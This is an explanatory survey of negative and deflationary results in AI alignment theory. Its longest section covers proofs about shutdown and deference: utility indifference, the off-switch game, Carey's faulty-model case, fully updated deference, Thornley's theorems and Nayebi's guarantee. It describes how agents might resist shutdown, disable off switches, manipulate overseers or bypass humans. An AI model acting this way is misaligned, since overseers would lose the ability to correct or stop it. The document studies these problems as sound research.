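# How AI alignment research handles negative and deflationary theoretical results

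## What negative and deflationary results are

Technical research on AI alignment aims to make capable AI systems act compatibly with human values, even under attack and in conditions their designers never tested. Most machine-learning research tries to show that a system can do something, and a benchmark score is decent evidence of that. Alignment researchers must instead justify confidence that a system will not do something, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls an evidence-of-absence problem. No finite set of tests can cover every input a general-purpose system may receive, so part of the field has tried to prove theorems that hold for whole classes of systems. Some of these theorems have turned out to be false, and others are true but weaker than their readers supposed.

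### Basic terms

A safety primitive is a basic mechanism or guarantee that supports a larger safety plan. The usual example is acceptance of shutdown, since a plan to switch off a faulty system works only if the system allows it. Another is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

A negative result is a finding that a method, conjecture or guarantee fails, or cannot hold under stated conditions. For example, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no rulebook of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program while refusing every unsafe one. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, asks for four kinds of negative results: impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalize an idea mathematically that failed for a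 reason the researcher can state. The last kind is easy to overlook because there was never a theorem to refute.

A deflationary result shows that a claim implies less, or needs more assumptions, than people thought, without refuting it. Such results can weaken alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list a proof from Yampolskiy's earlier work that AI is uncontrollable. They add that the proof is not fully rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions", meaning in special extreme cases.

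A partial win achieves part of a goal, or all of it only under restrictive assumptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are. A reader who expected nothing will count this as progress, but one who hoped for an unconditional guarantee may find it deflating, so whether a result is called deflationary depends partly on what people wanted from it.

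### Five ways a theoretical claim falls short

| What went wrong | What still stands | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The proof contains an error | The claim may yet be true | Correct the proof |
| A counterexample refutes the conjecture | At most a restricted version | Abandon the general claim |
| An impossibility theorem rules out the goal | Weaker goals | Weaken the requirement |
| The theorem holds, but its assumptions do not fit real systems | The mathematics | Test the assumption |
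| The theorem holds, but proves less than people cite it for | The theorem as stated | Cite it more narrowly |

An error in a proof does not make the claim false, as the history of the Jacobian conjecture in pure mathematics shows. The conjecture concerns the conditions under which a polynomial map can be reversed. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, but subtle errors invalidated every one, and the conjecture stayed open. Mathematicians went on proving restricted versions of it, and computations confirmed it in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. In 2026, a counterexample announced in a short social media post disproved the general statement but left the restricted versions intact.

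Alignment has had both kinds of failure in a single episode. A natural latent is a hidden variable that captures what parts of a system have in common, and its proponents hope that different minds would share such variables. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell posted *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a theorem meant to support that programme. It concerns a hidden variable that either of two observed variables is nearly enough, alone, to predict. According to the theorem, if the hidden variable is replaced with a fresh sample drawn using only one of the observed variables, the error grows at most ninefold. The proof shrank all the errors towards zero and then approximated them by their second-order terms, which is valid only if the two probabilities being compared become nearly equal. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen pointed out in the comments that they do not, because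 shrinking probabilities *p* and *q* to *zp* and *zq* leaves their ratio at *q*/*p*, however small *z* becomes.

A gap like that might have been repairable, but Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. In a later example from the same thread, the error grows without limit. So the theorem itself was false for that measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they were more than 80% confident of "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory", then proved a different lemma in the same thread.

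A counterexample matters more when more research depends on the conjecture it refutes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory institute, has been unusually open about this dependence. ARC's *A computational no coincidence principle* sets out a conjecture from 2023, roughly that a sufficiently surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation short enough to check. Its researchers described their belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for their belief in ARC's overall agenda. Refuting such a conjecture also removes a reason to pursue the agenda.

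Impossibility theorems are harder to respond to, because they leave a choice open. In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose a program tries to solve a puzzle and performs a forbidden action if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With a rulebook that could certify every safe program of this form, the gatekeeper could also confirm that each computation that never halts does not halt, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. The gatekeeper can catch any violation by watching a program for long enough, but can't clear every safe program this way.

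What should the gatekeeper give up? The theorem alone does not settle it. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, a study of impossibility results in physics, analyses such a theorem as a clash. On one side stand physical assumptions *P*, expressed in a mathematical structure *M* within a framework *F*. On the other stands a goal *G*, sometimes together with background assumptions *B*. Logic then yields only a disjunction:

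¬*G* ∨ ¬*P* ∨ ¬*B* ∨ ¬*F* ∨ ¬*M*

When a negative result shows that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, at least one of them has to be given up, and people tend to assume that it must be the goal. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that physicists could not combine the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles, except trivially. Most work on the question stopped. Within a few years three groups had combined them anyway, using a more general algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed. None of the groups was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not cite it.

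Pérez-Acle considers two ways around his own result. The first is to change the framework by putting a time limit on programs. Every rule then becomes checkable, though an always-correct checker must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. The second is to weaken the goal, so that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Programs in between may or may not be on the list. This weaker goal will often be good enough for a real gatekeeper.

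A valid theorem may not apply to the systems people care about. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could do serious damage only if its answers to many different questions all understated the harm in a matching way, that such patterns are rare before training begins, and that nothing in training rewards them. The last claim assumes a training process that never selects predictors for the downstream effects of their predictions. Today's chatbots do not meet this condition, since reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. The proposed design is meant to meet it, but one component, which turns raw text into records of who claimed what, so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Researchers would have to build the component to find out whether it behaves as the theorem requires, because rechecking the proof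 cannot show this.

Over-citation is the subtlest failure because the mathematics is correct. Dardashti recounts the standard case, in which John von Neumann claimed in 1932 to have proved that no hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected a few years later that he had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion. Two physicists unaware of her objection were still citing the proof as "decisive" in 1963. In 1966, John Bell showed that the formal argument did not support the informal claim. But Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread von Neumann, and that the argument establishes something important, though narrower. Pérez-Acle tries to prevent this kind of misuse by listing claims his paper does not make, including that deployed agents fail and that gatekeeping is hopeless.

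Not every result labeled an "impossibility" has been proven. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of impossibility theorems includes several entries that they mark as unproven. One is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Where the work is done

Company laboratories mostly run experiments on language models, and often publish them on their own sites. A typical example is a study that Anthropic posted on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. The study used AI agents as automated researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception, and tested the best method again on a model 4.5 times larger. Laboratories have the models and computing power for such work, and they also decide what to make public.

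Much of the conceptual and mathematical theory appears on online forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and often comes from small nonprofit institutes such as ARC or Timaeus. A post usually presents a conjecture or a proof, and sometimes a half-finished idea with a request for help. Readers criticize posts in the comments, and the process can be very public. In the natural-latents correction, for example, the researchers reported their doubts as they formed. The institutes also change quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had joined to form a new nonprofit called Sequent.

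University researchers write papers for journals and conferences, usually releasing a preprint first. These papers include formal theorems and surveys, such as those by Pérez-Acle and by Brcic and Yampolskiy. The founders of the Alignment Journal argued in *An alignment journal coming soon* that the existing publication system serves foundational alignment research poorly, which may help explain why so much of it is posted on forums.

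These settings overlap. Bengio and colleagues work at a nonprofit, LawZero, and at several universities, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser to the Alignment Journal, holds posts at OpenAI and the University of Toronto. Still, the setting affects how visible a failure is. Readers can point out an error in a forum post directly beneath the claim, whereas a method that a company tried and dropped may leave no public record.

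### Publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency for successful results to be written up and accepted more often than failures. It requires no dishonesty. If a group tries many ideas and writes papers only about those that worked, each paper may be accurate, but together they make success look far more common than it was. Researchers call the unpublished results the file drawer.

*Reproducibility* (2025) concludes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because journals reject them, writing them up takes time, they earn few citations, and funders prefer good news. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) adds the economic argument that leaving failures unpublished made sense as long as finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it.

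Researchers have measured the effect in other sciences. Social Science Space cites work by Hopewell and colleagues in which papers with statistically significant results were about four times as likely to be published as papers with negative results. It also cites Daniele Fanelli's finding that, among papers that declared a hypothesis test, the share reporting a negative outcome fell from 30% in 1990 to 14% in 2007. That decline is only suggestive, since researchers might also have become better at choosing hypotheses. The problem can also begin before a paper reaches an editor. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues that linked selective reporting to a "file drawer" of unpublished null results. According to Social Science Space, the same team found that researchers are less likely to write up null results.

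None of these figures comes from alignment research, and theory differs from experiment in that a counterexample is itself a discovery its finder can publish, though an abandoned proof attempt has no such appeal. The bias can also favour either optimism or pessimism, because a team promoting a safety method has reason to leave out its failures, while a team warning of danger may be tempted to leave out the trials in which the model behaved well. One remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers record an experiment before they know its outcome. Aaron Scher proposed a public database for this in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, and suggested small grants for writing up negative results as a cheaper alternative.

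### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof settles a formal claim within the model its author chose. Pérez-Acle's result on confidentiality, for instance, assumes an observer who sees what a program publishes but not when, and who cannot tell a stopped program from a slow one. A different definition of confidentiality would need a different proof. His theorems also concern the worst case. He ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs to see how often the difficulty arises, and found that it comes from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper rather than from typical ones.

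An experiment tests one implementation under the conditions its designers tried. Before anyone found the flaw in the resampling theorem, Wentworth and Lorell searched numerically for the largest possible error, and their plot stayed well within the bound. The search did turn up some violations, but they attributed these to rounding error. One of the two people who later refuted the theorem also blamed rounding error at first, and spent a full day looking for the supposed bug. The violations occurred when almost all the probability was on a single outcome, and it took exact symbolic computation to confirm that they were real.

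A count means little without a known denominator. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample covered training methods, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, with no category for pure theory. Counting published papers also leaves out projects that failed before anyone wrote a paper, and the number of those matters most when estimating how often safety proposals fail.

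Testimony shows the motives people report. According to Clark, the founders of Sequent started it because "alignment is not on track". This is good evidence of the reason they gave for leaving their previous posts, but much weaker evidence about the state of alignment, because founders of a new organisation are hardly neutral on that question. Testimony is most informative when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when ARC's researchers named an unproved conjecture that their own agenda partly depends on.

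## Proofs about shutdown and deference to humans

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually achieve more while running. Designers can add a shutdown button, but a capable agent might disable it, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build a second system without one. For more than a decade, researchers have looked for goals and decision rules that provably remove the incentive to resist shutdown in these ways. They want the agent to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge.

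### Utility indifference

The standard statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. Their agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score. The programmers have one scoring rule for normal work, *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, and another, *U*ₛ, which rewards a safe shutdown. They want to combine the two into a single utility function *U* that meets five requirements:

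- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it maximizes *U*ₙ.

The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does. But the agent compares the utility it expects in each case. If shutdown yields too little utility, the agent will accept some loss to keep the programmers away from the button. If it yields too much, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so that the programmers react.

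Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a remedy. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the guard or the detonator, so Armstrong asked how to make the AI indifferent instead. The 2015 paper works this out for an agent that takes an action *a*₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again:

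*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*₁]

Here E[…] is the score the agent expects after its first action. The correction term *f* is the score the agent would have expected without a button press, minus the score it expects from shutting down. If carrying on would score 100 and shutting down would score 3, the correction is 97, and the agent expects 100 either way.

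The formula does make the agent shut down when the button is pressed. The correction depends only on the first action, so it cannot affect the second, and after a press the agent takes the action that maximizes *U*ₛ. The agent also won't give up any *U*ₙ just to make a press more or less likely. This does not settle the requirements about preventing and causing a press, because before the press the agent behaves exactly like a *U*ₙ-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button, which has odd consequences.

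Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent counts only the cases where nobody presses the button, and in those cases the coin now always lands heads, so building the arm has a value of 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. By the same logic, the agent would remove any device that pressed the button after heads, so it violates both requirements. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that humans would press it.

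The agent doesn't meet the requirement about successors. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site won't do even a little extra work to make the machines obey shutdown commands. This is true however large a penalty *U*ₛ assigns to machines that keep running, because *f* cancels the penalty. The agent meets the last requirement only in a technical sense, because it maximizes *U*ₙ with the same false certainty about the button.

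Armstrong and his co-authors described all of these problems in the paper that set out the formula, and concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist". They thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the news management. They were less hopeful about fixing the successor problem, since the refund is central to how indifference works. A further version by Armstrong avoided the successor problem, but the agent still acted on incorrect beliefs and took bad gambles.

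Holtman (2019) later offered a partial repair in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designing a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proving that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In these universes, the agent even has an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break it.

### The off-switch game

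A group at Berkeley instead tried making the agent unsure of its own goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot both work to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, and the robot has to learn them from what the human does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. The robot in the game can take some action at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

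Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone. The paper's main theorem generalizes this result. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

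If the human errs half the time, half of the good actions go ahead, which adds 3.5, and so do half of the bad ones, which subtracts 3. Waiting is then worth 0.5, less than the 1 from acting at once, so the robot has no reason to ask. More generally, if the human errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, and the robot stops deferring once *e* passes about 46%. This threshold depends on how unsure the robot is. If it were 95% confident that the action was good, it would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than about 10% of the time.

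Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the same point in their own paper. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

where π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its true value rises, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Doubt on the robot's side and good judgement on the human's side push Δ up, while a strong opinion on the robot's side pushes it down. A robot with no doubt at all defers only to a perfectly rational human. Sometimes this is what people would want, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't simply add more doubt, either. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will wait more often but be less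 useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The original off-switch game assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption. A more recent version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), confirms that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a fallible human. If asking also lowers the robot's payoff, such a robot has no reason to defer even to a human who never errs.

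Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed it. In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and the payoffs are:

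| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an AI that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational human can still have reason to bypass her. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, is an obvious remedy, but it can make the AI defer less often.

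The robot might also misread the human. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) described a robot deciding whether to book a hotel. The robot thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the owner's answer is misleading, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself, the robot does better to book without asking. Neth also pointed out that the robot must be certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and if there is any chance of failing at it, a rational agent would turn down free information in some situation.

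In these cases the robot's behaviour is fairly benign, since its model of the human is correct and it bypasses her because doing so serves her better on average. Cases in which the model is wrong are more worrying.

### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer has flipped a sign, so the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is higher than the value of the safe action whatever the system learns about θ, so no advice from the human will stop it.

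The faulty system meets the bad value of θ in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, which averages to 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games cannot make up for this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates no benefit from obeying the command. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the robot reasons from a correct model.

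Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown command gives the human an expected payoff of 0.9, but the system still avoids the button if it can find a way to. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes systems that are working properly shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the system worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. He concluded that a button meant as a last resort shouldn't depend on everything else being right. He recommended a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and thought it quite feasible to design one within CIRL.

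His paper appeared about ten months after the off-switch game. It removes much of the theorem's value as a safety guarantee, because people mostly want an off switch for systems they have specified badly. It does not contradict the theorem, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecified models as future work.

### Fully updated deference

A second objection from MIRI applies even when the code has no bugs. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article from about 2017, begins with a case that supports deference. An AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first must be wrong. If no single plan does well on both of the other functions, the AI may prefer to shut down and leave matters to the humans, who know which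 is right.

But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself, probably better than they would. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. In the earlier example, suppose the robot could disable its switch, find out for certain whether the action was good, and then decide whether to take it. It would get 7, as much as by deferring to a perfect human and more than by deferring to a fallible one.

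According to Arbital, designers who made the AI believe that it had nothing more to learn from watching people would undermine its reason for deferring, since it defers only because it thinks human behaviour tracks the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also seen the difficulty. In their conclusion, they named as an important limitation that the robot's only source of information about the goal is the human's use of the switch. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

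Whether an AI's resistance to shutdown matters depends on what the AI finally learns. An AI that resisted shutdown but worked out exactly what people wanted and did it would be alarming but harmless. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this question between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

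Russell replied that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. Even then, if the AI's goal differed by only 0.1% from the true one, people would get at least 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He added that if watching and waiting is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody should mind it, and if it isn't, the AI has reason to ask permission for that too.

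Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring once it expects no further useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thought that any learning rule anyone could currently write would be far from human values by that point. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI whose rule was missing one line would not let anyone add it.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI can end up with a mistaken model of human preferences that no evidence will correct. Neither side has a theorem about that. The objection does show, more narrowly, that uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect against errors in the rule for resolving that uncertainty. In a LessWrong discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter found the objection not very compelling and rejected the uncertainty approach on other grounds. The same commenter agreed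 that uncertainty makes a difference only "as long as there is still information to be gained".

### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published theorems on which kinds of agent will interfere with a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the main one. The agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to press it, and each choice changes the probability of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

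- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect.
- It does not mind if probability moves between prospects that it finds equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and reasoning backwards.
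- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

If such an agent prefers a prospect in which the shutdown button stays unpressed to one in which it is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to press the button. Most agents with a task will expect to achieve more by continuing to run.

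In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) accept that an AI may have a preference about being shut down, and they choose the safer one. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, so that a system that became dangerously capable would tend to switch itself off, which would alert people to the danger. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

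Thornley's own proposed solution is to give the agent no preference in either direction. Exact indifference is too fragile for this, because any small change in the agent's prospects would create a preference. By contrast, someone may have no preference between careers in nursing and music, and still have none if one of the salaries rose by ten dollars. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. He has proved that POST, combined with some other conditions, yields an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He has also argued that so-called coherence theorems do not rule out such agents.

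Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it makes agents pass up large gains. Researchers working with Thornley train agents to collect coins on a small grid, using rewards that make them choose each run length equally often. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent reaches a button that extends it, and the longer run offers more coins. An ordinary agent always goes for the button, while the POST agent would go for it only half the time even if the longer run offered a million coins. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins collected. It is hard to see how they could avoid this loss entirely, though, since an agent that stays on to collect more coins might also resist shutdown.

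Thorstad also offers a deflationary reading of the theorem. People cite the shutdown problem in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but in Thornley's model nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds a stage in which a human can make that request. The request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so the agent may now prefer to stop. An agent that cares at all about human wishes will also see a difference between obeying and disobeying, which violates the sixth assumption. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on the pavement but drops it when told to.

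This narrows what the theorem can support. However, the point about evidence repeats the off-switch argument, which Carey showed fails for agents with the wrong model. The point about caring assumes that the agent has at least some regard for human wishes. Thorstad answers that failing to align an AI perfectly is very different from building one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how training turns out, which neither the theorem nor the reply to it can settle.

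### Nayebi's guarantee

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, contains the most ambitious positive result so far. It begins with an impossibility theorem, which shows that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where an agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero, rewire its own reward to a very high constant, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly scores as good.

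Nayebi's solution uses five separate rewards in strict order of priority. In earlier work he had proved lower bounds on the cost of aligning AI with many values at once, so he wanted a short list:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch in working order.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Avoiding irreversible changes.
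5. Doing the task, for a payoff of at most *B*.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ and minimum gaps between them. One condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅, which ensures that no gain from lying, side effects or the task can offset the loss from failing to wait. In a single round, every optimal agent then waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible changes, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds regardless of what each side knows or how irrational the human is, so the examples from Garber and colleagues and from Neth do not affect it.

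The result is robust because the designer rewards deference directly. In the off-switch game, deference follows from the robot's doubt about its goal, but here it is part of the goal, and the theorem establishes that the reward for it is large enough. Nayebi handles successors in a similar way. Under utility indifference, the agent had no reason to build obedient successors, so Nayebi defines creating a sub-agent to include copying the five rewards.

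Soares and colleagues had considered something similar in 2015 and rejected it. They argued that an agent that wants to deceive people will respond to a penalty for deception by looking for methods that the definition of deception misses. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi holds that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine learning problem of learning the five rewards accurately. In the single-round case, the probability of a safety failure rises at most in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. But this bound is useful only if those errors are small, and a flipped sign like the one in Carey's example would be a very large error.

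The guarantee over many rounds is much weaker. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now. The theorem requires three safety margins each to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅. The margin for irreversible changes is less than α₄, and *M* is more than 4α₄ because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) < 1/8, which means γ < 1/9.

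An agent with such a steep discount values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Larger weights don't loosen this restriction, because they raise both sides of the condition. Even for these agents, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with every extra round. A better proof might remove the restriction, since the four safety rewards depend only on the current round.

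Nayebi states other limits. Corrigibility does not by itself make an agent beneficial, so a separate theorem on human benefit also assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping. If an attacker modifies the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, but checks over a fixed number of steps are still feasible. Like Pérez-Acle's result on rulebooks, this undecidability follows from the halting problem. The suggested measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but extending them to agents that work for hours is an open problem.

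*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these approaches. It adds a shutdown command to the assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities resemble Nayebi's priorities in that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

### Where each step stands

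The off-switch theorem still holds for a rational, fully informed human and a robot with a correct model, and Nayebi's single-round theorem holds under its stated conditions. None of the limits found later came from an error in a proof. The table lists the limits on each step and how long after the original claim each one appeared.

| Step | Status | Who found the limit | Where | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
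| Utility indifference as a full solution | Refuted | Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong | Workshop paper | 5 years |
| Off-switch game with a fallible human | Narrowed | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Original paper | None |
| Off-switch game with a faulty reward model | Narrowed | Carey | Preprint | 10 months |
| Off-switch game with other sources of information | Narrowed; importance disputed | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Arbital | Original paper; website | None; about a year |
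| Off-switch game with a partly informed human | Narrowed | Garber and colleagues | AAAI conference | 8 years |
| Off-switch game with misleading signals | Narrowed | Neth | *Philosophical Studies* | 8 years |
| Thornley's theorem as evidence of catastrophic risk | Theorem standing, use narrowed | Thorstad | Preprint | 2 years |
| Nayebi's guarantee over many rounds | Standing, for very short-sighted agents | Follows from the theorem's own conditions | Original paper | None |

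## The theory of AI debate and the problem of hidden errors

Nayebi's agent waits for a human to approve its actions, which helps only if the human can tell good actions from bad ones. Judging them gets harder as AI systems take on work that people can't check unaided, such as very long proofs or large codebases. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the main proposals for solving it.

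### The original claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, not compare every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

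To find out which problems debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, which is roughly the standard for a feasible computation. NP contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. A judge that could only check a single AI's answers would be limited to NP.

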